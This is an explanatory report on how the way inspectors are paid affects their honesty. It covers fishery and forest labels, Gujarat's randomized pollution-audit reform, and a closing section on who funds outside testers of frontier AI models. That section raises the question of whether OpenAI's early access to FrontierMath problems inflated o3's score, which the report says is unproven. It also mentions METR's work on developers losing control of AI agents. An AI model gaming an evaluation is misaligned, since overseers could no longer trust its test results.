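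That only one objection in 19 succeeded does not show that the certifiers were biased. The adjudicator, a lawyer, decided only whether the certifier had made an error, not whether the fishery was sustainable, and such a narrow test would be expected to produce a low success rate with or without bias. The rate still looks bad, because objectors had to pay up to £15,000, and later £5,000, and presumably picked their strongest cases. However, some of the people who wrote the review also worked for groups that had lost objections. Two MSC scientists replied in the same journal that objections often improve an assessment even when the fishery keeps its certificate, for example by adding conditions.

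A draft report by WWF, the conservation group that had founded the MSC with the food company Unilever, was leaked in 2016. According to National Fisherman, the draft said that "circumstantial evidence is accumulating" that royalties conflicted with the MSC's role as an impartial standard setter, and accused the MSC of weakening rules against overfishing while it pursued growth. David Agnew, the MSC's science and standards director, denied any conflict and called the claims unsubstantiated. WWF knew the MSC well, but the MSC could have grown and weakened its rules without one causing the other.

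*Small Is Beautiful, but Large Is Certified* (Le Manach et al., 2020) compared the fisheries that the MSC certified with those it showed in its publicity. Small fisheries using low-impact gear supplied about 7% of the certified catch between 2009 and 2017 but appeared in nearly half of the photographs. This is better evidence of misleading marketing than of lenient verdicts. A large fleet can spread the cost of an assessment over far more fish, so it would be more likely to apply even if every certifier were strict. The MSC does have a financial reason to welcome large fisheries, since its royalties depend on the value of fish sold. It spends 5% of its royalties on grants to fisheries, and 40% of the grant money since 2019 has gone to developing economies.

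### Would the MSC turn away a big fishery?

Mackerel and herring fisheries in the north-east Atlantic lost their certification because the countries that share the stocks could not agree on how much each should catch. The MSC lost royalties on the products, and it still reported the effect in its accounts in 2025. So the system can punish large fisheries. However, a failure to agree quotas is public and impossible to deny, unlike a crew's habit of throwing unwanted fish overboard, so it leaves a certifier little room for leniency.

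The MSC's latest standard is a harder case. The MSC released version 3 in 2023, with tougher requirements on matters such as shark finning, and many fisheries reacted badly. The MSC's accounts list this reaction among its major risks, immediately after its dependence on "a single charging point" for 90% of its revenue. Certified fisheries now have until November 2030 to adopt the current version, and in 2026 the MSC was still working on revisions meant partly to increase fisheries' confidence in the standard.

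One would expect this behaviour from a label owner that feared losing customers, but also from a careful one whose new tests proved too complicated to apply. The details of the final version matter because clearer evidence requirements would help honest certifiers, whereas weaker limits on harm to endangered species would mainly help the fleets.

### Why pass rates prove so little

Certified stocks tend to be healthier than others. Gutiérrez and colleagues (2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified stocks and found that 74% of the certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, against 44% of the others. Agnew and several other MSC employees co-wrote the paper. Froese and Proelss (2012) were much more critical. They reported that 31% of the MSC-certified stocks with enough data were both overfished and still subject to overfishing. Agnew and colleagues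 replied that the study's definition of "overfished" was too strict, because a stock naturally fluctuates around its target and may fall somewhat below it without being in danger. Froese and Proelss still thought it reasonable to buy certified fish, because healthy stocks were three to four times as common among certified seafood as elsewhere.

A shopper can take some comfort from this, but it is weak evidence of whether certifiers are lenient. Suppose 30 of 100 fisheries meet the standard. All 30 apply, along with three that do not meet it. A strict certifier passes 30 of the 33, or 91%. A certifier that passes everyone has a pass rate of 100%. If the three weaker fisheries first pay for a private trial assessment and then decide not to apply, both certifiers pass every applicant.

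Comparing stocks has the same weakness. Well-run fisheries apply first because certification takes them little extra effort, so even a certifier that passed every applicant would have a list on which 91% of fisheries met the standard, compared with none of the 67 that stayed away. This could explain both the MSC's high pass rate, which critics treat as proof of corruption, and the healthy stocks that its supporters treat as proof of rigour.

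To detect leniency, researchers need to look at borderline applicants or compare different certifiers' treatment of similar ones.

### Strict and lenient forest auditors

Isman made this second kind of comparison for FSC. She collected data on all the forests that held a certificate for at least a year between 2015 and 2019, including which certifier inspected each forest and how many violations the certifier reported each year. Managers have to correct violations to keep their certificates, so a certifier that reports few saves them money. She found that some certifiers were considerably more rigorous than others, and that managers were willing to pay substantially more for the lenient ones.

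A long list of violations can mean either a badly run forest or a strict auditor. Isman separated the two with a statistical model, and the size of her estimates depends on the model's assumptions. But all the forests in her data had sought certification, so her comparison largely avoids the problem of well-run producers applying first. Her study is the best evidence that certifier shopping happens under either label.

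The finding also complicates the common complaint that FSC certifiers compete on price and cut corners to keep their fees low. Tammy Coe, who managed quality at the Rainforest Alliance when it was an FSC certifier, disputed that complaint in *Can CBs deliver independent audits?* (2017). She said that certifiers could compete on quality, and that they rotated their auditors and did not judge them by how many clients they kept. Isman's results support Coe's view that managers don't simply choose the cheapest audit, but they also suggest that managers pay extra partly for leniency.

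Isman then simulated what would happen if the accreditor excluded the most lenient certifiers. Certified forests would become more sustainable, but some managers would give up the label and their forests would get worse. Raising the minimum level of rigour would therefore improve total quality across certified and uncertified forests at first, but raising it too far would reduce it. In a voluntary scheme, some tolerance may do more good than perfect strictness, although Isman concludes that FSC could still achieve more than it does.

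A change to FSC's own rules had a similar effect. From 2014, FSC sought to require certified operations to preserve at least 80% of their intact forest landscapes, large areas with very little human disturbance. In another study in the thesis, Isman and her co-authors found that Russian logging concessions containing such landscapes then became less likely to obtain or keep a certificate than concessions without them. The forests that stayed certified showed signs of better conservation, but tree loss inside the intact areas did not fall measurably.

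Auditors can also miss violations for reasons unrelated to who pays them. Researchers in Brazil found that FSC auditors failed to ensure that companies fully met the scheme's labour and environmental requirements, according to *Scientists urge revision of sustainable forest product certification indicators* from the CGIAR Research Program on Forests, Trees and Agroforestry. The researchers blamed unclear indicators and a lack of transparency.

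Studies of the forests themselves have had mixed results. Eco-Business' *Is eco-certification the solution to forest destruction?* describes a study in which certified forests in Indonesia had a 5% lower rate of forest loss than others. Blackman and colleagues (2018) found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation in Mexico, and Isman cites other studies that found small or insignificant differences. FSC prefers a recent study of 70 countries, which found that certification helps to maintain or increase forest cover. But national totals are a weak test, because a country with effective forest agencies may have both more certificates and less deforestation.

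### Illegal wood with a label

Earthsight, a British investigative group, has linked Ikea, a founding member of FSC, to illegally cut wood from certified forests in Ukraine and Siberia. Some of the Siberian wood came from forests that were supposed to be protected. Earthsight describes the cases in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*.

After the Ukrainian investigation, FSC (2020) pointed to a new national standard that required systematic checks of certificate holders' activities for corruption risks. It also said it suspends or terminates the certificates of companies that break the law. Earthsight replied that this leaves the certifiers who approved those companies unpunished, which, if true, means certifiers have little reason to fear the accreditor.

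Even when FSC punishes a company, it may end the penalty early. In October 2022 it blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese wood pellet maker, for making false claims about its products. The company was supposed to stay out for three and a half years, according to Earthsight, but FSC let it return after 14 months.

These cases show that illegal wood gets certified, but not how often this happens across FSC's 1,678 forest certificates, because campaigners investigate the places where they expect to find it. It is also unclear whether fees were responsible in Ukraine, where corruption and weak law enforcement could have caused a publicly paid auditor to fail too.

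Much of the fraud probably happens after the wood leaves the forest. FSC has about 68,000 certificates for companies that process or trade wood, forty times as many as for forests. Each company's auditor sees only that company's books, so a trader can claim to have sold more certified wood than it bought unless someone compares its records with its suppliers'. FSC makes this comparison for some high-risk supply chains, and in 2025 it launched a tracking platform called FSC Trace. Assigning auditors at random would not solve this problem, because even an honest auditor can miss the fraud when they see only one side of a transaction.

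### When a producer can change labels

A forest company that dislikes FSC's rules can apply instead to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). European forest owners founded PEFC in 1999, and it now covers more forest than FSC. Choosing an easier label resembles certifier shopping, but it puts pressure on the label owner rather than the certifier, and a stricter accreditor would increase that pressure.

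In theory, such rivals may or may not do harm. Fischer and Lyon (2014) modelled a market in which an environmental group and an industry each offer a label. They found that the two labels together can produce smaller environmental benefits than the environmental group's label alone, because some producers choose the easier one. But the industry's label can also attract producers who would not have met the stricter standard.

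Large buyers can limit the damage. Most of the big Alaska salmon processors left the MSC in 2012 in favour of a certificate backed by the state's seafood industry. Many returned in 2015, largely because European customers wanted MSC certification. Some buyers are stricter than the label. In 2009 the British supermarket Waitrose refused New Zealand hoki, which the MSC had certified, because the fleet used bottom trawls. A supermarket with a reputation to protect can be a better check than shoppers, few of whom know how the labels differ.

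### The votes on who pays the auditor

Companies have much more formal power in FSC than in the MSC. The MSC's trustees choose their own successors and take advice from a council that includes the fishing industry and conservationists. FSC has about 1,200 members in environmental, social and economic chambers, and each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of size. A motion needs two-thirds of the total vote and a majority in every chamber, so the economic chamber, where forest and timber companies sit, can block a change but cannot pass one alone.

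The economic chamber used this power in 2017 to block four motions that had won two-thirds of the total vote and failed only because it opposed them, according to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017). Neither of the other chambers blocked a motion this way in the ballots for which FSC published figures. One of the four motions would have made digital maps of certified forests' boundaries available, which would have helped outsiders check for illegal logging. In 2022 the economic chamber narrowly blocked a motion for mandatory tracing of certified wood that had won 74% of the total vote.

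The environmental chamber has sometimes supported looser rules as well. FSC used to refuse certification to plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. In 2022 members moved the cutoff to 2020, with 90% support in the environmental chamber. Supporters hoped that companies would repair past damage to be readmitted. The change could also bring FSC some very large fee payers, but it is hard to explain the environmental groups' votes as a favour to those companies.

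Proposals to stop producers from hiring their own auditors have a long history at FSC. World Rainforest Movement's *The rot at the core of the FSC apple* suggested that companies contract with FSC's secretariat, which would pass the work to certifiers. In 2017 members debated Motion 61, on whether certifiers could be independent of the clients who pay them. Coe opposed its first draft as too prescriptive. She argued that small certifiers need predictable business, that an auditor who knows a company works more efficiently, and that removing the choice of certifier goes against the spirit of a voluntary system. She suggested setting a minimum number of auditor days instead.

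The members amended the motion to ask only for an independent review of the auditing system, and it passed with 83% of the vote, including 65% of the economic chamber. According to Earthsight, the resulting report accepted that the payment link threatened the system and recommended more research into how widespread the problem was. At the 2021 assembly, FSC cited higher costs and the risk that fewer companies would seek certification, and did not pursue the matter further. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) runs a similar label. Its *Delinking Auditors from the operations they audit* records that members voted 126 to 101 against even drawing up procedures to separate auditors from the companies they audit.

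FSC's most recent assembly, in Panama in October 2025, passed 16 of the 36 motions that reached a vote. Members agreed to evaluate a digital system for tracking volumes of wood, three years after the economic chamber blocked mandatory tracing. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists proposals on certification integrity and the oversight of auditors, but none of their titles mention who should pay the auditors. FSC is also revising its rules for certifiers, and *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) covers a draft with an annex on avoiding conflicts of interest.

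The fear of losing producers is reasonable, given what Isman found. The objection about cost is weaker, because producers could pay roughly what they pay now to a common fund that hires the auditors. FSC could try this in one country by assigning auditors to some forests at random, letting other managers choose their own, and comparing the violations reported in the two groups. FSC could afford the trial, since it held $60 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough for nearly ten months of spending.

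## Which changes in who pays have made inspectors more truthful?

In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to half of the factories, and a common fund paid the auditors' fees. False reports that a factory met its pollution limits fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. But the trial also introduced surprise re-checks and, later, pay for accuracy, so the change in who paid was only one part of the reform. Studies of other inspectors suggest that the source of the money matters less than who picks the inspector and whether anybody checks the work.

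### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, recommend improvements, and report to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

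The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and set safeguards, which Duflo and colleagues list. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. The board could strike off an auditor for filing a false report and void that auditor's reports for other clients.

These rules achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost roughly 40,000. The board did not believe the reports and barely looked at them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

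### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile mills. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a fund the researchers had raised, which covered the measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.

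In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000.

### What the auditors and factories did

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked factories still under the old rules. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean factories, which suggests that many auditors were making up numbers without measuring anything.

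Under the old rules, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a factory complied, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Inspectors still invented some readings, since 39% of the particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

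About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's habits probably explain this, because they made an honest report most dangerous for the worst polluters. The board seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off power.

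The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules push up the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

### Which part did the work?

Every factory under the new rules got the full set of changes, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The 80% fall in false reports comes from the last season of 2010, when all four changes were in force, so nobody can say how much false reports would have fallen if only the payer had changed.

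Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution starting in the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other changes had some effect on their own. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although actual pollution seems to have been falling. This suggests that accuracy pay helped too, but it is a comparison over time, so something else could have changed at the same moment.

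The re-checks seem to have worked even where factories still chose and paid their auditors. Once the colleges began re-checking some factories under the old rules, the firms that audited them became more accurate at other factories under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, inspectors who expect a re-check may report more accurately whoever pays the fee.

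The higher fee alone can't have made auditors much more truthful. They earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but taking the measurements cost them about 26,000 more than making them up. On average, honest work paid slightly less than fabrication had under the old rules, and an auditor who didn't fear a re-check would have earned the most by taking the larger fee and still inventing the readings.

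The parts also support one another. In terms of the boiler example, random assignment removes the future fees at stake (F) and re-checks raise the chance of exposure (p). Accuracy pay adds an immediate loss for an auditor whose readings are wrong. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in work, however well the pool paid. A government that copied only one part of the package should not expect the full 80%.

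### What Gujarat kept

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study. J-PAL reports that software has drawn the auditors at random since March 2015, so the board's officials cannot choose them either. Factories again pay for their audits, but they pay a fixed sum for an auditor they did not choose. Because the sum is fixed in advance, there is no obvious room to pay auditors for accuracy. The board also promised to have auditors' work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

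India's national audit office (CAG) later looked at reports on 26 industrial units from 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six assessed how much air pollution the unit emitted, and the public could not see the environmental information, according to its *Performance Audit Report of “Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat”* (2022). Random assignment does not stop an auditor from leaving something out, especially if nobody will re-check the work. CAG did not test whether the readings in the reports were true, so its findings don't show whether the gain in honesty lasted.

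India adopted national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment, but they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to let a company pick its own auditor. They leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. Re-checks may also be scarce, because 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant. If an official's report contradicts an auditor's, the official's normally prevails, which could expose a dishonest auditor but could also let an easily influenced official overrule an honest one.

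### Clothing factories and car exhausts

Global brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the same individual had audited the factory before.

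This is the most direct evidence on the payer alone, but the payer was not assigned at random. Brands may pay for audits mainly at factories they already distrust, where auditors would find more violations whoever paid. Factors other than money also influenced auditors. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reported that experienced and highly trained auditors were the most stringent, as were teams that included women.

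Vehicle testing provides better evidence on competition. Many American states require cars to pass an emissions test. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* counts 27 states that license competing private firms to do the testing, 11 that use state-run facilities, one that uses both, and one that licenses a private monopoly. A dishonest tester can repeat the test until a borderline car passes, or test a cleaner car in its place.

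Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used records of 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that the danger of lenient testing is greatest where rules restrict price competition, because testers may then compete by offering easier tests. A fixed fee could therefore do harm wherever customers choose the inspector. In Gujarat, the factories could not choose their auditors, so the auditors had no reason to compete this way.

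### Letting someone else choose the inspector

Having a third party assign the auditor is the change with the best evidence, but few governments have tried it. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

The United States came close to ending banks' choice of who rates their securities. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that banks submit each new complex security to a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would assign a rating agency at random, HousingWire reported. Congress told the SEC to study the idea and to adopt it unless another system would serve investors better, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. But under the US Code (2020), the SEC had to act only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could decide not to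 act.

The SEC's report of December 2012 weighed three options, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick: assigning the agencies, expanding an existing programme that gives agencies access to the data of issuers that have not hired them, and finding new ways of paying for accuracy. It recommended a roundtable as the next step. SEC staff wanted more research before deciding, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The assignment system was never set up.

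The plan would have ended shopping for the initial rating, but bankers who knew each agency's model could still have designed a security to pass whichever one the board drew. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work might also have become careless, since a second inspector can't check a mortgage security's rating ten days later the way one can remeasure a smokestack's emissions.

Assigning auditors also gives power to whoever runs the process. Debadityo Sinha of the Indian legal think tank Vidhi warned Mongabay India that the agency overseeing the new auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it is not independent. Drawing names at random by computer helps, but someone still decides which auditors go into the draw.

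### Sending the bill to the users

Users who pay for an inspection gain a say in it, but this helps only if they want to hear bad news. A brand that fears a scandal may well want to know about a locked fire exit at a supplier, or it may prefer a clean certificate to show customers. SPERI, a research institute at the University of Sheffield, interviewed 25 auditors, executives, campaigners and suppliers between 2012 and 2014, and concluded that factory audits were "working" for corporations while failing workers. The workers had the most to gain from strict audits but did not pay for them.

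The history of bond ratings showed that investors can also want generous ratings, and that they may stop paying once copies are easy to get.

### Rotation and bans on advice

Compulsory rotation limits how long an inspector can keep the same customer. Suppose Northgate, the boiler certifier, could serve each manufacturer for only three years. In the first year, a lenient verdict would protect two more years of fees, worth $200,000 after costs, instead of ten years' worth. If Northgate could replace the customers it lost to rotation, it would still stand to lose $20 million if exposed, so leniency would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 1%, rather than 5%.

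That calculation assumes that the next customers do not care how lenient Northgate is, but a lenient record helps to attract customers who want an easy pass. Gujarat had a three-year limit all along, and its auditors still invented readings. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation for American company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Rotation also means losing the previous auditor's knowledge of the company. A new auditor needs time to learn a large company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex settings should last longer than a year. Keeping the same audit firm but sending a different person would lose less knowledge. Short and colleagues' finding about returning auditors supports this option, although the firm would still want to keep the customer.

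Banning inspectors from selling advice addresses a different source of income. If Northgate also earned $300,000 a year advising a manufacturer on boiler design, it would risk much more than the certification fee by failing the boiler, and it might be judging its own design. American law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the firms they judge. India's 2025 rules forbid auditors from auditing projects whose environmental impact assessments they prepared. But an inspector that sells no advice still wants next year's inspection fee. Strict bans can also rule out useful advice, such as the recommendations for cutting pollution that Gujarat's original scheme required from auditors.

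### Penalties and published error rates

Liability for false certificates raises L, the loss that follows exposure, but it does little when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure were one in a thousand, a penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the $1 million that Northgate gains by passing a bad boiler, and Northgate would go bankrupt before paying it. Courts can also be slow, as they were with the ship inspector RINA after the Erika oil spill. Gujarat's auditors risked losing their licences for a false report, but that threat had little effect before anyone re-checked their work.

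Inspectors who fear lawsuits may also become too strict or refuse risky customers altogether. A modest penalty imposed soon after a re-check is probably a better deterrent than a huge one that is rarely imposed. India's new rules let the government bar auditors who falsify or conceal data, and their effect will depend on how often officials check.

Published error rates let outsiders compare inspectors, as port authorities' figures do for the societies that inspect ships. The US Code requires a rating agency applying for recognition to supply statistics on how its ratings have performed over the short, medium and long term. For a new kind of security, those statistics become available after investors have already lost their money.

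Customers may use the figures to find either accurate inspectors or lenient ones. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market, while Isman found forest managers paying more for leniency. If factories choose their own inspectors, a public table of errors could help the worst polluters find the auditors most likely to miss something. Ship inspection partly avoids this because port authorities use the table to decide which ships to examine.

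Publicity can also affect the regulator. In Maharashtra, a neighbouring state, the pollution board began publishing star ratings of large factories in 2017, based on government tests. Early results described by J-PAL suggest that the board was more likely to send publicly rated factories a notice that could lead to legal action.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Most of these remedies act on the inspector's verdict, so they leave several other distortions untouched.

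| Remedy | Distortion it treats | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Certifier shopping, and leniency to keep a customer | Industry or government influences whoever runs the assignment |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | Contingent fees, and prices too low to cover the work | Inspectors keep the money and skip the work |
| Random re-checks | Invented or missing measurements | The re-checkers collude, or nobody can repeat the measurement |
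| Pay for accuracy | Carelessness and false readings | The re-check is itself unreliable |
| Payment by users | Leniency toward a paying supplier or issuer | The users want a favourable verdict too |
| Compulsory rotation | Familiarity, and dependence on one customer's future fees | A lenient reputation attracts the next customer |
| Ban on selling advice | Leniency to protect consulting income, and inspectors judging their own work | The inspection fee is still at stake |
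| Liability for false certificates | Leniency that costs the inspector nothing | Courts act late or not at all |
| Published error rates | Bad work that outsiders cannot see | Customers use the figures to find a lenient inspector |
| **None of these** | A standard that is too weak | Example: the UN carbon board's list of technologies that qualified automatically |
| **None of these** | A body that earns more when the activity grows | Example: seabed royalties |
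| **None of these** | A mistake shared by inspectors and re-checkers | Example: underestimating how many mortgages could default together |
| **None of these** | A regulator that ignores honest reports | Example: small violations in Gujarat, which seldom led to severe penalties |

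## Who pays the outside testers of frontier AI models now?

Most of the best-known outside testers of frontier AI models rely on public money or donations rather than fees from the models' developers. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and donors fund METR, the most prominent nonprofit. Developers do pay the firms that certify their management systems, and Anthropic now pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. But even a tester that refuses a developer's money needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, and usually has to let the developer remove confidential details from the published results. In the autumn of 2026, these conditions visibly limited what testers not paid by developers could report.

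### Public money and voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million of public money and is part of Britain's science ministry. It tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers rather than under a legal power to inspect, so a developer can decline. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Most of the detailed terms are not public, so outsiders cannot see what the developers supply for free or what they can keep from being published.

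Governments also have other business with the companies they test. In July 2025 the British government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered closer work with the institute and possible uses of OpenAI's products in public services. Nothing suggests that this made any test more lenient, but a ministry that hopes to attract a company's investment has some interest in that company's test results.

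The public often learns the results of outside tests from the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among the testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

### Donations and free computing

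METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. According to its own description of its funding, it relies on donations, has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does accept a significant amount of free model use from developers, which is valuable because running AI agents through many long tasks is expensive and only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

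Other testers may accept payment. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It offers to compensate them in money or free model use, though some decline, and states that payment never depends on the results. A flat payment avoids the problem of a contingent fee, but OpenAI still chooses which testers to invite next time.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that refusing fees has not made METR independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

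METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A tester that cared only about keeping its access would hardly have published either review. But METR didn't tell Anthropic to stop using a model in either one, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond to a verdict that was much harder to accept.

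### The exam that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. At the same time, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support of the benchmark, which Epoch had not previously disclosed.

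In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, and had only verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

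In a fuller account, Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. This does not prove OpenAI cheated in December, because Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different version of the model.

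OpenAI also paid for a harder set of 50 problems later that year. This time Epoch disclosed the funding from the start and held back 20 problems as an independent check.

Epoch's payment did not depend on o3 getting a high score. The damage came from the secrecy clause and from OpenAI's ownership of the questions, and Epoch reduced both problems while still taking the money. Disclosure and a reserved set of questions are fairly easy to adopt, but they work only for tests that the developer cannot see in advance. An assessor who examines a company's own records has no comparable material to withhold from the company.

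### Firms that developers pay

Companies seeking certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, hire and pay the certifier themselves, as shipowners and forest managers do. The standard sets out how a company should manage its AI work, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own procedures, and the certifier checks that the company does so. Anthropic, which announced its certification in January 2025, was certified by Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board.

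The price of such an audit and the auditor's full report are normally private. The public sees a certificate and a description of what it covers. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks in between, so the certifier has a financial reason to keep the customer. ISO's rules forbid certifiers from selling consulting on the systems they certify, but let the customer choose the certifier.

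Misunderstanding what the certificate means is probably a greater danger than a lenient audit. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, just as Northgate could honestly certify dangerous boilers under a weak standard.

Accenture's work for Anthropic involves a much closer examination of the models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture staff will work inside the company, test its models and safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better and does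 not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. The company as a whole would therefore depend little on Anthropic, but Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, could depend on it far more. Reynolds and Francis, however, found no sign that such dependence made auditors' local offices lenient. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology regardless of what Anthropic pays it.

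Anthropic's planned spending on paid evaluation is large by the standards of nonprofit testing. In late 2025, METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year (METR 2025). Anthropic plans to spend about forty times that amount.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than Accenture does. Operational independence is harder to achieve because Anthropic supplies six METR employees with equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

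Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

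That is a reasonable concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The October assessment dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research, which rivals would especially like to know.

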